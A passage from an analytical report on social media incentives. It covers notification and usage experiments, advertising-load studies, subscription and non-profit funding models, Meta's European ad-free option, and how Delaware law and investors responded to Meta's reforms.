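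None of these trials isolates the effect of the notifications that social media platforms send to draw people back, because the trials also silenced messages from family and work. Most notifications come from messaging apps. A more useful experiment would block only the notifications a platform sends on its own initiative, such as suggested posts and digests, and leave personal messages alone. People would give up much less, so they might still feel calmer without becoming more worried.

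### How much use people would rather avoid

A notification may benefit a platform beyond the visit it prompts, because visits can become a habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured the strength of this habit in *Digital Addiction* (2022), and their 2026 policy brief of the same name gives the main figures. In the 2020 experiment mentioned earlier, participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. "Social media" in the results therefore includes ordinary browsing.

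For three weeks, randomly chosen participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their usual use. They used these apps for 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a 39% reduction. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using them for 12 minutes a day less, about a fifth of the original reduction. If habits strengthen with use in the same way that they weaken without it, a notification that brings somebody back today also makes them slightly more likely to come back next month.

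To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. It was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they could simply decide to stop.

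The researchers then put both results into an economic model and calculated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no trouble sticking to their plans. They didn't count habit itself as a problem, since people also form habits they are happy with, but habit turns a lapse today into more use later. Poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

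The estimate comes from adults with an average age of 34, whom the researchers recruited through Facebook ads early in the pandemic, before short videos became the main content in many feeds. It covers everything that makes these apps hard to stop using, so it doesn't show how much notifications contribute. It also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the apps. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, far less than their estimates of what people gain from social media.

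The effects on well-being were modest too. People who were paid to cut down improved by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not clearly change. In the notification trials, too, the gains were mostly in attention.

### Facebook's test of sending fewer

In a test lasting more than a year, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it considered relevant. They spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more time on it than people who still got the usual notifications, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

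Reformers hope for results like this, in which the company did better by interrupting people less, but a test of the usual length would not have shown it. Workshop participants said that when a social network changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows smoothly, a two-week test would pick up only about 28% of it. The effects of changing notifications may appear on a different timescale, but Facebook's test suggests that they can be just as slow.

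The test does less to answer the critics. Facebook's users got fewer interruptions but spent more time on the service, which benefited the company but not users who had hoped to use it less. People may learn to trust notifications more once a platform removes the dull ones. This helps people who want to hear from friends, but an advertising-funded company would make the same change if it cared only about how much time people spent on its service.

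Other companies can't count on the same reward. The workshop participants thought that long-term effects are seldom the opposite of short-term ones, and that public accounts exaggerate how often this happens because reversals make better stories. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two months as after two weeks. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a clear result in one direction had turned into a clear result in the other. Pinterest spent more than a year testing badges, the small numbers on an app's icon that show something new is waiting. The badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, so a company that removed them would have to accept having fewer daily users.

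However, two months may be too short to catch a reversal like Facebook's. Sigerson and colleagues also note that teams usually end a test early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad. Reforms that do badly in their first weeks therefore rarely get the chance to recover, and nobody knows how many would have.

Twitter and Instagram both cut some notifications without losing users, but Twitter's two stricter versions reduced its daily users by 0.2% to 0.3% within 33 days. Those losses might have reversed over a year, as Facebook's did, or they might have grown. Most platforms probably send some notifications that benefit neither the company nor the user. They can drop these without losing visits, but cutting further would probably reduce visits.

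### What Apple and Google could change

Apps also compete for the same screen. Pielot and Rello compare notifications to a common pasture that every farmer overgrazes: each app gains by sending more, until people get so tired of notifications that they silence them all and every app loses. One platform can't prevent this by holding back. Apple and Google could, because their software runs nearly all smartphones and they can set terms for every app without waiting for a law or a court order on notification hours.

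Defaults would matter most. Pielot and Rello cite research in which only about 10% of people used finer controls, such as changing notification settings for individual apps. One of the researchers behind the batching trial urged both companies, in an article for The Conversation, to make batching easier. Apple added a scheduled summary to the iPhone in 2021, but users have to turn it on. A stronger default would deliver messages from people immediately and everything else in two or three batches a day. Users should be able to turn this default off, because Fitz and colleagues suspect that some of the anxiety in their trial came from an app whose settings people couldn't change.

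Apple and Google have different reasons to act. Apple earns most of its money by selling devices and services, so it would lose little if people opened Instagram less often. It would also gain little, unless customers chose its phones because they interrupt less. Google earns most of its money from advertising and owns YouTube, so a strict default on Android would reduce visits to YouTube. If Google made an exception for YouTube, the makers of rival apps would have good grounds to complain.

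Apple and Google already offer tools, called Screen Time and Digital Wellbeing, that show people their screen time and let them set limits. These tools probably achieve little. Allcott and colleagues report that people rarely use the built-in limits, partly because the companies bury them in settings menus, and that users can override a limit as soon as they reach it. In their experiment, the researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched the amount of use each considered ideal, which helps to explain why 89% took part. Those who used the limits each cut their use by about 25 minutes a day. If only one phone owner in twenty did so, with the same effect, average use would fall by little more than a minute a day.

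A short delay might make limits harder to ignore while still letting people extend them. Allcott and colleagues let some participants extend their limits at once, made others wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes for an extension to take effect, and allowed others no extensions. The idea is that temptation fades quickly, so someone deciding whether to use Instagram five minutes from now will choose more as they would have that morning. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the same kind of pause would shorten compulsive visits. People may abandon the tool if the wait is too long, and nobody has yet worked out the best length.

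Limits of this kind help adults who know they have a problem and want to act on it. Teenagers may not have decided how much social media is good for them, so a voluntary tool may not appeal to them, and much depends on their parents. Georgetown University's *Digital Detoxes Work. Here's What Reduced Screen Time Can Do For You* recommends charging the phone outside the bedroom. This stops notifications from waking a teenager at night, whatever the platform sends, but somebody has to make the rule and keep to it.

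## Whether subscriptions or other funding would remove the problem

Time limits, batched notifications and gentler rankings all leave the platform selling attention. Some critics would rather have users pay a monthly subscription, so that the company has to satisfy them well enough that they renew. Whether users would be better off depends partly on how much they mind the ads, which two experiments on Facebook have measured. It also depends on what the company would then do with its feed, which is much harder to find out.

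### How much people mind the ads

The 13% figure for Facebook comes from a study of advertising loads by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. 1,810 American users joined the experiment between June and December 2024 and installed an extension in their desktop browsers. After six weeks of observation, the extension began hiding most ads from one group. For another group, it replaced ads with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else, so people saw about as many ads as before but less relevant ones. Each group had its own comparison group, and the changes lasted about 19 weeks.

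| | Most ads hidden | Ads chosen for somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising's share of what people saw | −82% | Same by design |
| Time on Facebook, first six weeks | +6% (0.65 minutes a day) | No clear change |
| Time on Facebook, all 19 weeks | +0.57 minutes a day | −13% (1.7 minutes a day) |
| Payment people wanted for leaving Facebook for four weeks | No clear change | No clear change |

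Removing four-fifths of the ads raised time on Facebook by 6%, an elasticity of only about 0.07. The rise could be chance, although analyses that limit the influence of a few extreme users show a clearer increase. Worse targeting reduced time by more, but only after the first six weeks, perhaps because people learned gradually that the ads were no longer relevant. Some of them may have liked the relevant ads. They didn't clearly value Facebook any less, so the minutes they gave up may not have been worth much to them, but the sample was too small to be sure.

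A much larger experiment, which Facebook began in 2013, keeps ads out of the feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared 53,083 people with and without ads in 13 countries. In spring 2022 the researchers offered each person between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and later made the offer real for a few of those who accepted. The typical user wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook without ads and $31.04 to give it up with them, a difference that could easily be chance. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Four of the seven researchers work at Meta, and a fifth did during the research.

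These results suggest that ads are a small nuisance, but the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of $3.18 a month or more. Facebook's average monthly revenue per user worldwide was also $3.18, so the nuisance to users could have been worth nearly as much as the ads earned the company without the difference showing up. Goodman and colleagues' estimate of 68 cents a day for American users comes to about $20 a month, so researchers don't agree on how much of a nuisance ads are.

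Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their results to simulate three versions of Facebook: the current one, an ad-free version with a single fee, and a version that lets users choose between ads and paying. The advertising version made about as much profit as the subscription version and benefited users more, because people tolerate ads but leave when they have to pay, and network effects add to the loss. When users could choose, about 17% paid, and profits and user benefits hardly changed.

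The profit result depends heavily on an assumption about what people would pay to stay on Facebook. The researchers knew only how much money people wanted for leaving. Drawing on an earlier survey, they assumed that people would pay 5% of that sum to stay, so somebody who wanted $60 to leave would pay $3 to stay. If the true figure were 10%, the most profitable fee and the income from it would both roughly double. Advertising income would not change, so subscriptions would clearly earn more. Users would probably still do better under advertising in the simulation, because a profit-maximising fee would take much of the benefit and drive some people away.

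### What the comparison holds fixed

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues state that their conclusion holds for a given quality of content. That condition is the main point in dispute, because critics object less to the ads than to what a company does to its feed to show more of them. In both experiments, people without ads still got a feed that Facebook had designed for a business funded by advertising. The experiments therefore measure what it is like to be one of the few users without ads, and can't establish what Facebook would be like if it had never sold any. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the content might change if everybody's ads disappeared.

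In the earlier invented example, a feed with harmful posts was worth $4 a month to the user, and a feed without them was worth $6. The table adds some possible fees and, for simplicity, leaves out any annoyance from the ads themselves.

| | Value of the feed | Fee | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, with harmful posts | $4 | $0 | $4.00 |
| Subscription, same feed | $4 | $3 | $1.00 |
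| Subscription, without harmful posts | $6 | $3 | $3.00 |
| Subscription, without harmful posts, lower fee | $6 | $1.50 | $4.50 |

The simulation compares the first two rows, and advertising does much better. Critics expect a subscription company to offer the better feed in the last two rows. Even then, the user benefits only if the fee is below $2. The company was earning $9.36 a month from advertising, so it would not switch to subscriptions voluntarily.

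However, these values include only what the user notices. Suppose the harmful posts also cost the user another $3 a month in lost sleep that they blame on something else. The better feed would be worth having at any fee below $5. Experiments that ask people how much they would need to be paid to leave can't measure this loss, because people who don't recognise a harm won't take it into account when they name a price.

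### Why some models favour subscriptions

Two models come out against advertising, for different reasons. In the first, by Acemoglu and colleagues, the harm comes from what people buy. An ad tells users something about whether a product suits them, but it sometimes appeals to people the product doesn't suit. Sophisticated users allow for this and naive users don't allow for it enough. After seeing an appealing ad, a user's belief that the product is right for them is:

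belief = (share of products that suit × chance that a suitable product appeals) / (total chance that the product appeals)

Suppose half of products suit a given user, and ads make 80% of suitable products and 40% of unsuitable ones look appealing. A sophisticated user, who knows these rates, is then 67% confident that an appealing product is right for them. A naive user who thinks only 10% of unsuitable products look appealing is 89% confident, and so buys too much.

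On average, advertising doesn't change how much sophisticated users buy, because the ads that attract them and the ads that put them off cancel out. The advertiser's extra profit therefore comes from naive users, which is why the platform shows so many ads. In the simplest version of the model, sophisticated users leave the platform but still pay the higher price that naive users' demand allows, and both groups are worse off than if the platform did not exist. The argument would fail if all users judged ads correctly.

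This model is compatible with the nine-year experiment. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the main harm from ads may come from their effects on whole markets, such as higher prices, which people pay whether or not they see the ads. An experiment that removes ads from one user's feed would not measure this harm. Some ads also do much more harm than raising prices. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, which Europeans saw billions of times. Some used AI to show public figures appearing to endorse fake investments. Meta can still contest the finding.

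Bhargava (2023), in *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, deals with a question that Acemoglu and colleagues leave out, how absorbing the platform makes itself. Two platforms have equally good content. One is free, sells attention and chooses how addictive its design will be. The other charges a fee. Some people like a more addictive service and always choose the free platform, and if the content is good enough, the two platforms split everybody else equally:

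subscription platform's share = ½ × (1 − share of people drawn to addictive design)

If a fifth of people are drawn to addictive design, the subscription platform gets 40% of users. Competition for the people who aren't also makes the free platform less addictive than it would be as a monopoly. But if half are drawn to it, the subscription platform gets only 25%, and the free one is twice as addictive as in the first case. Network effects put the subscription platform at a further disadvantage, because the free platform starts with more users. Bhargava proposes taxing platforms on the hours people spend on them and returning the money as vouchers for subscription fees.

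Bhargava assumes that the subscription platform uses no addictive design. The model can therefore show whether such a platform would survive, but not that charging a fee would lead a company to avoid addictive design. A subscription company may also profit from harmful posts if they make its network livelier, as the earlier model of harmful but engaging content allows.

Economists also disagree about how advertising affects quality more generally. In Bhargava's model, an advertising platform sometimes spends more on content than a subscription platform would, since good content also holds attention. Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, find that more profitable ads can weaken a platform's reason to invest in quality, even if the platform also charges some users. When ads pay well, the platform wants to offer non-paying users more content. But better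 free content gives users less reason to pay, so improving it reduces subscription income. There were good practical reasons to hold quality constant in the ad-load simulation, but these models give no reason to expect that it would stay constant.

### Meta's ad-free version in Europe

Meta has sold an ad-free version of Facebook and Instagram in the European Union since November 2023, and later introduced one in the United Kingdom. It created the EU version in response to privacy and competition law, and the long argument over it has mostly been about data.

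Meta at first made EU users choose between letting it use their personal data for targeted ads and paying a monthly fee. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million for this under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that a company must offer a less personalised but equivalent version to users who don't let it combine their data across its services. According to *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?*, the Commission accepts that a service may get worse as a direct result of using less data, but rejects a fee as an extra condition of access.

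Meta appealed. Lamb (2025), in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, presented the company's argument that the Commission had ignored a 2023 judgment of the EU's highest court. That judgment had left room for a company to charge an appropriate fee for a version that doesn't use people's data in this way. Meta also argues in its appeal that the Commission wrongly assessed the ad-free option (MLex, *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court*, 2025).

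By then Meta had added a free option with less personalised ads, and the Commission pressed it to present the choice more clearly. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that from January 2026 users could choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for less personalised ones. Meta (2026) says it has shown the new screens to all users but still fundamentally disagrees with the Commission. BEUC's *Meta's latest consent-for-ads model still unlawful according to consumer groups' analysis* objects that the design and wording of the screens steer people towards full personalisation, and calls for regular fines until this stops.

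Both choices leave users with a feed that Meta ranks for engagement. Someone who pays gets the same kind of feed without ads and may use it more. In the two experiments, people without ads spent about 6% and 10% more time on Facebook, which would be 3 to 5 extra minutes a day for someone who spends 50 minutes there. Less personalised ads might reduce use, since untargeted ads reduced time by 13% in the long run. Meta's option keeps some targeting, though, so any fall would probably be smaller. The Commission has reached a preliminary finding against Meta in a separate case about the feed's design, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

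Subscription take-up in the EU and the UK would be a useful check on the simulation's 17%, although that figure comes from American desktop users and assumes a fee chosen to maximise profit. Meta's accounts show that about 2% of its revenue comes from sources other than advertising, including headsets as well as subscriptions, so fees can't yet be a large part of the business. Even if 17% of users paid, the other 83% would still see ads, and a company that builds one feed for both groups would have little reason to stop designing it around the users who see ads.

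### Subscribers' time also matters to a company

A service that relied entirely on subscriptions would have a stronger reason to change its feed. Substack's *The internet needs better rules, not stricter referees* argues that people may read things that make them angry but "won't hate-pay or doom-subscribe". Substack has an interest in this argument because it sells newsletter subscriptions. Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which distinguishes considered choices from impulsive ones, gives the argument some support, because deciding whether to pay is a considered choice and much scrolling is impulsive.

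Subscription companies also pursue viewing time. In 2017, when Netflix carried no ads, its chief executive, Reed Hastings, told investors that the company was competing with sleep. People who watch a lot are less likely to cancel, so viewing hours are a convenient measure of subscriber satisfaction, but they have the same faults as they do in a social media feed.

The incentive to increase viewing time is still weaker under subscriptions than under advertising. Suppose that 90% of people who watch for 20 minutes a day renew each month, compared with 97% of those who watch for an hour or more. A subscription company would have a reason to get people from 20 minutes to an hour but would gain nothing from a second hour, while an advertising company could earn twice as much from two hours as from one. A fee would therefore protect the heaviest users most, provided that the company examined its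 data closely enough to notice that renewals stopped rising after an hour.

A fee also doesn't ensure that what people pay for is good for them or for anyone else. Some readers, for example, will pay a writer to insult their political opponents. In *The case for new social media business models* (Brown), a report on a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the data scientist Hilary Mason points out that a creator with paying followers may still spread harmful material.

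A company that starts without ads may add them later. Platform Papers' *Advertising is an emergent property* describes a pattern in which successful platforms first avoid ads to protect their users' experience, then add them once they are large enough to sell prominence. Netflix did this and now sells subscriptions with and without ads. At streaming services that offer both, 46% of subscriptions include ads, according to a 2025 figure cited by Acemoglu and colleagues. A social network without ads would face the same temptation, because its investors could see the income it was giving up by not selling them.

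### Non-profit, co-operative and public networks

Other owners might not feel that temptation. Besides subscriptions, Cheng and colleagues list public funding, donations to a non-profit, ownership by members, and an open protocol on which companies can build and sell services as alternatives to advertising. They don't test any of them, and nobody has run a public or co-operative social network on the scale of Facebook.

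Mastodon is the best-known non-profit example. It relies on donations, and volunteers run many of the separate servers that make up the network. No part of it earns more when people scroll for longer. But Mastodon is tiny compared with Instagram, and the people who choose it are unusual, so a calmer atmosphere there would be weak evidence of what the same funding would do for a billion users.

A non-profit of that size would first struggle to raise enough money. If 2% of users gave $3 a month, it would have 6 cents per user a month. Meta earns 19 cents a day per person from advertising, or nearly $6 a month, which is almost a hundred times as much. A non-profit wouldn't need Meta's profits or its spending on AI, but it would still have to pay for servers and for moderators who understand dozens of languages. With too few moderators, it might reduce compulsive scrolling but allow more abuse.

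Bluesky is a company with private investors, but it builds on an open protocol that lets people choose feeds made by others and move their accounts elsewhere. If Bluesky filled its own feed with ads, users could in principle leave without losing their contacts. The ability to leave protects users more reliably than a promise from the current managers would, if good alternatives exist and somebody can afford to run them.

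Public funding would be more secure than donations, but it could give a government influence over a place where people criticise it. Public broadcasters watch their audience figures because they have to justify their funding, so a public network might still pursue engagement to some extent. In a co-operative, members could vote for a ranking that suits them, but those most likely to vote would probably be the keenest users, who may least want to change the feed.

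Like Bhargava's subscription platform, all these networks have the problem that most people's friends are on other platforms. This is one reason to try to improve advertising-funded platforms as well. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman (2024), in *Advertising*, argue that advertising can serve the public if regulation requires platforms to do things that benefit users even when shareholders and advertisers gain nothing.

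### Which harms would go with the ads

The harms people blame on social media have several causes, and only some depend on who pays. The table shows what would probably happen if subscriptions replaced advertising entirely.

| Harm | Main cause | With a subscription and no ads |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads, misleading ads and tracking for targeting | Advertising | Would mostly disappear, though scammers could still post and send messages |
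| Feeds and notifications that keep people longer than they want | Income from each minute, and the use of time as a measure of satisfaction | Would probably shrink, most of all for heavy users |
| Unhappy comparison with other people | Status-seeking | Would remain |
| Staying only because everybody else does | Network effects | Would remain |
| Bullying, blackmail and approaches from strangers | Scale and open contact | Would mostly remain, though a fee would make fake accounts more expensive |

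The third row has the best evidence, which comes from Facebook's arrival at American colleges. Students would still have compared themselves with their classmates if each had paid a few dollars a month for Facebook. Changes to the product, such as hiding like counts, could reduce comparison under any kind of funding, but a company that depends on advertising has more to lose if those changes also reduce the time people spend on the product.

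Subscriptions might even worsen the problem in the fourth row, because if most people decide to pay, those who can't afford to will be left out. A subscription does give people a regular reason to ask whether they want to stay, which a free service doesn't.

### Who loses access when a service charges

Advertising lets richer users subsidise poorer ones without noticing. In early 2022 Facebook earned $16.10 a month from the average user in the United States and Canada but $3.18 from the average user worldwide, according to company figures cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. People in poor countries get much the same service although advertisers pay little to reach them. A subscription service could charge less in those countries, as streaming services do, but would struggle to charge poorer users less than richer ones within the same country. In the simulation, the subscription platform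 charges everyone the same fee, while the advertising platform can vary its ad load and ad prices from user to user.

At the panel that Brown describes, the management professor Sinan Aral said that people who couldn't pay would lose access to job advertisements, business tools, human contact and important information. The marketing professor Scott Galloway worried that a paywall around the most reliable news would leave those who couldn't pay with worse sources. Small firms that find customers through cheap targeted ads would also suffer.

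A fee could work as parental permission, since few young users could pay without an adult's help. That might protect some 12-year-olds, but it would also divide school classes by family income, and the children left out would not necessarily be those most at risk from the platform.

A platform could charge only for posting. Mason praised MetaFilter, a community blog that is free to read but charges $5 before anyone can comment. Most people can afford the fee, but it discourages those who would otherwise open one abusive account after another. However, MetaFilter has never tried to become very large. A network that people use to see their friends' holiday photos would lose many of those photos if each friend had to pay before posting.

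Most large platforms would probably keep a free version with ads next to the paid one, as Meta does in Europe. Nobody would lose access, but people who could afford the fee would be the first to avoid the ads. Acemoglu and colleagues find that offering both versions can make users worse off than advertising alone, because sophisticated users pay to avoid the ads and the platform can then design the free version for people who trust ads too much.

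## Whether a stock-market listing prevents reform

Meta, Snap, Pinterest and YouTube's owner, Alphabet, are all listed on a stock market. People who doubt that such companies can reform often blame the listing, and they tend to conflate three claims: that the law obliges directors to maximise profit, that investors punish companies that don't, and that managers' pay and internal targets reward growth. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

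### What the law asks of directors

Delaware's company law covers many of America's largest firms, and it covered Meta in the leading case on this question, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). Laster, a judge at the state's Court of Chancery, wrote that directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders. They may help users, employees or anybody else, provided that stockholders benefit too. Courts rarely enforce this duty against an ordinary business decision, because under the business judgment rule they normally won't overturn a choice that directors made in good faith, with reasonable information and no conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly.

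One case Laster discusses shows how much discretion this leaves directors. A company was about to sell part of its business for roughly $700 a share. Before the sale closed, its directors used a contractual right to buy out retired employees at $162.46 a share, which left $60 million more for the other stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in the directors' favour. Laster adds that they could instead have let the retirees keep their shares, if they believed that treating former staff well would help the company in the long run.

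A board that chose a gentler feed could give a similar reason. In the earlier invented example, the feed without harmful posts earned $78 more per user over the whole time the user stayed. A court would not normally check whether the directors had correctly estimated how quickly users would leave.

The law is much stricter once a board decides to sell the company for cash. The directors must then get stockholders the best price, because the stockholders will have no stake in the company's future. This rule comes from a 1986 case about the cosmetics firm Revlon. It applied to Twitter's board in 2022, when the board agreed to sell the company to Elon Musk for about $44 billion. The board could not have accepted a lower bid from someone who promised to treat users better.

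James McRitchie, the Meta shareholder who brought the 2024 case, wanted directors to have a wider duty. Institutional investors owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of them invested across the whole market, so their returns depended more on the economy than on any one company. McRitchie argued that Meta's directors had harmed these investors by pursuing engagement at the expense of everybody else.

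Suppose a new design adds $1 billion to Meta's profits but costs other companies $3 billion, for instance because their employees sleep badly. A fund that owns 1% of every company gains $10 million from Meta and loses $30 million on the others. Zuckerberg, who owned 13.6% of Meta, gains $136 million and loses very little if most of his wealth is in Meta.

Laster accepted that a company can profit by harming others, but dismissed the claim for several reasons:

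- Delaware's highest court had repeatedly ruled that directors serve stockholders only as investors in that company. They owe no such duty to the same people as lenders or employees, and Laster saw no reason to treat their investments in other companies differently. A lower court could not change this.
- Delaware is a small state. If it made directors answer for harm to the wider economy, companies could incorporate somewhere else.
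- Governments can regulate harm directly, and company law supports them. A director who knowingly breaks the law for profit is disloyal to the company, even if the fine is smaller than the gain.
- A company that wants its directors to serve diversified investors can already write this into its charter.

A ban enforced by fines is therefore stronger than a tax of the same size. Directors could compare a tax on late-night use with the advertising revenue from that use and decide to pay, but they can't make the same choice about a fine for breaking a curfew.

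CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees with the result but argues that Laster described directors' freedom too narrowly. Companies already adapt their strategies to suit diversified investors, and on this view a board may give up some profit to avoid harming others. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, Meta argued in its defence that directors may consider wider interests but don't have to. Meta won with that argument, so it can hardly claim that the law stops it from making its feed safer.

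Even if McRitchie had won, directors would have had to consider only harm that reduced the value of shareholders' other investments, so a 14-year-old's unhappiness would have mattered little unless it eventually cost some company money.

### How investors reacted

Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) has told investors on several occasions about changes that might reduce use or slow its growth. The table shows what happened to its shares and what else investors learned or already knew.

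| Date | Announcement | Change in share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2018 (day after the announcement) | Feed changes expected to reduce time spent | −4.5% | One analyst found that use was already falling |
| 31 January 2018 | Earlier changes had cut use by 50 million hours a day | −5%, then a recovery to +1.4% | First ever fall in daily users in the United States and Canada |
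| 26 July 2018 (day after the announcement) | Slower revenue growth to come | −19% | Revenue and user growth below forecasts, rising costs |
| 26 August 2026 | Settlement with states over teenagers' use | About +1% | End of a trial that might have cost far more |

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands. The shares fell by $8.39 to $179.37 the next day (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Facebook share price hit by news feed changes*, 2018). Zuckerberg owned more than 400 million of them (Morris, *Mark Zuckerberg Has Lost This Much Money for Changing Facebook's Feed*, 2018), so the fall cost him over $3.3 billion on paper. But Fortune (2018) quotes one analyst who thought that happier users could lead to higher ad prices, and another who called the overhaul right for long-term engagement.

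Later that month Facebook reported that it had already reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, mainly by showing fewer viral videos. The shares fell 5% at first (CBS News, *Facebook Users Are Spending Less Time On The Site; Stock Falls 5%*), but soon recovered and were up 1.4% (OZY, *Facebook Usage Declines While Profits Soar*, 2018).

By 25 July the shares stood at $217.50, about 16% above their price before the January announcement. Facebook then warned that its revenue growth would slow in each of the next two quarters. The next day its market value fell by $119 billion, which CBS News' *Facebook Stock Suffers Largest One-Day Drop In History, Shedding $119 Billion* describes as the largest one-day loss in American market history.

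Restraint was only part of the reason Facebook's shares collapsed. Ortutay (2018) reports that Facebook expected slower growth because it was promoting newer products that earned less, such as Stories, as well as giving users more choice about privacy. Axios' *Facebook stock plummets after warning of slower revenue growth* (2018) reports that Zuckerberg also said spending on security would reduce profits. The shares had been rising so fast that the collapse only took them back to their level in early May.

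A textbook formula helps to explain why a warning about growth can do so much damage. If profits grow at a steady rate for ever, a share is worth:

share price = next year's profit per share / (return investors require − growth rate)

Suppose a company will earn $5 per share next year, its profits grow by 5% a year and investors require a return of 10%. Each share is worth $100. If a reform reduces profits by 5% but growth continues at the same rate, the price falls to $95. If the reform instead leads investors to expect growth of 4% a year, the price falls to about $83. A listed company therefore has more to fear from a reform that investors expect to slow its growth than from one that only reduces profits by a known amount.

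The 2026 settlement seems to have been of the second kind. Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps and pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) puts that at roughly 1% of the company's expected revenue. Before the trial, Meta said four of the states were seeking up to $1.4 trillion in penalties. The states suggested a figure closer to $200 billion, according to *Meta reaches $21.2b settlement over social media harms to children* (The Straits Times, 2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars.

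If investors had given the states a one-in-ten chance of winning $200 billion, they would have expected the trial to cost Meta $20 billion on average. A $17 billion settlement would then be good news, even if the limits on teenagers cost Meta another $2 billion. So the rise in Meta's share price doesn't show that investors approved of the limits, or that they thought the limits would cost nothing.

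Competitors' shares fell on the same day, Alphabet's by about 1.4% and Snap's by more than 8%, according to The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026). Investors probably expected Snap to face similar limits or payments, because its shares should have risen if they had expected teenagers to leave Instagram for Snapchat. Snap did settle a lawsuit over addictive design in November. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it fits the view that a rule that applies to every company costs the industry more than one that only moves users between apps.

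Share prices show how investors' expectations of profit changed, but not whether those expectations were right or whether a reform helped users. The effect of one announcement is also hard to separate from that of other news. Meta's shares rose by 5% in October 2026 after results that included the charge for the settlement, but Euronews attributed the rise to revenue growth in its headline, *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026). And nobody can observe how investors would have reacted to reforms that managers never announced because they feared the reaction.

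### Pay, targets and the choices managers made

Managers have a personal reason to care about the share price, because companies pay them partly in shares. Meta gives its executives large share grants, and when McRitchie sued, it required outside directors to hold at least $750,000 of its stock. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, held almost $290 million of Meta stock in June 2022. A fall of 4.5%, like the one in January 2018, would have cost her about $13 million. McRitchie complained that Meta's pay schemes rewarded only the company's own financial performance, so an executive earned nothing extra for preventing harm elsewhere.

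Within a company, a team whose target is the time users spend on the platform will record a safety change as a failure if it reduces that time. Both private and listed companies can set this target or choose another, such as the share of users who later regret a visit.

Documents that Frances Haugen disclosed describe several decisions in which safety competed with growth. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on them in 2021, and McRitchie used its articles in the lawsuit. Laster had to assume that McRitchie's account was true when deciding whether the case could go ahead, so the ruling doesn't confirm any of it.

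According to Meta's internal reports, greater use of Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. McRitchie says Meta took no action because it needed young users to protect its revenue. About 22 million American teenagers logged into Instagram each day, compared with 5 million on Facebook.

After engagement fell, Facebook changed its ranking to favour reshared posts. According to internal memos, this raised engagement but made Facebook "an angrier place". McRitchie alleges that Zuckerberg refused changes that would have reduced the anger but also lowered engagement. The description fits the overhaul announced in January 2018. If that was the same change, investors sold their shares because they expected engagement to fall, but the company's memos later recorded a rise.

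A company can offer a safety feature without changing much, as Instagram did with like counts. When it made hiding them optional in 2021, it said some people had found hidden counts helpful and others annoying. According to Meta's own figures, very few users turn the option on. Hidden counts will now be the default for teenagers in the states that joined the 2026 settlement.

Meta denies wrongdoing. In 2022, shareholders proposed that it investigate harms, including harms to mental health. Its board opposed the proposal and pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety. McRitchie replied that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021. Meta could therefore have afforded to spend more on safety, but the comparison doesn't show what the extra money would have achieved. In response to the states, Meta argued that it could not have misled anyone about addiction, because "social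 media addiction" is not a recognised psychiatric condition.

The public could have learned much more about such decisions from the 2026 trials, but the states' federal trial, which began on 18 August, ended in the settlement eight days later. Rossini points out that evidence about Meta's research on young users, and about how its lawyers handled the findings, will therefore remain only partly public.

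### Founders, private owners and public-benefit companies

If outside investors were the main obstacle, companies whose investors have little power ought to behave differently. Meta is one of them, because it has dual-class shares, a structure that gives founders more votes per share than other investors. Its publicly traded shares carry one vote each and insiders' shares carry ten. At the time of the ruling, Zuckerberg held 350 million of the ten-vote shares, which gave him 3.5 billion votes. His 13.6% stake implies that other people owned about 2.2 billion shares. If these all carried one vote, the calculation is:

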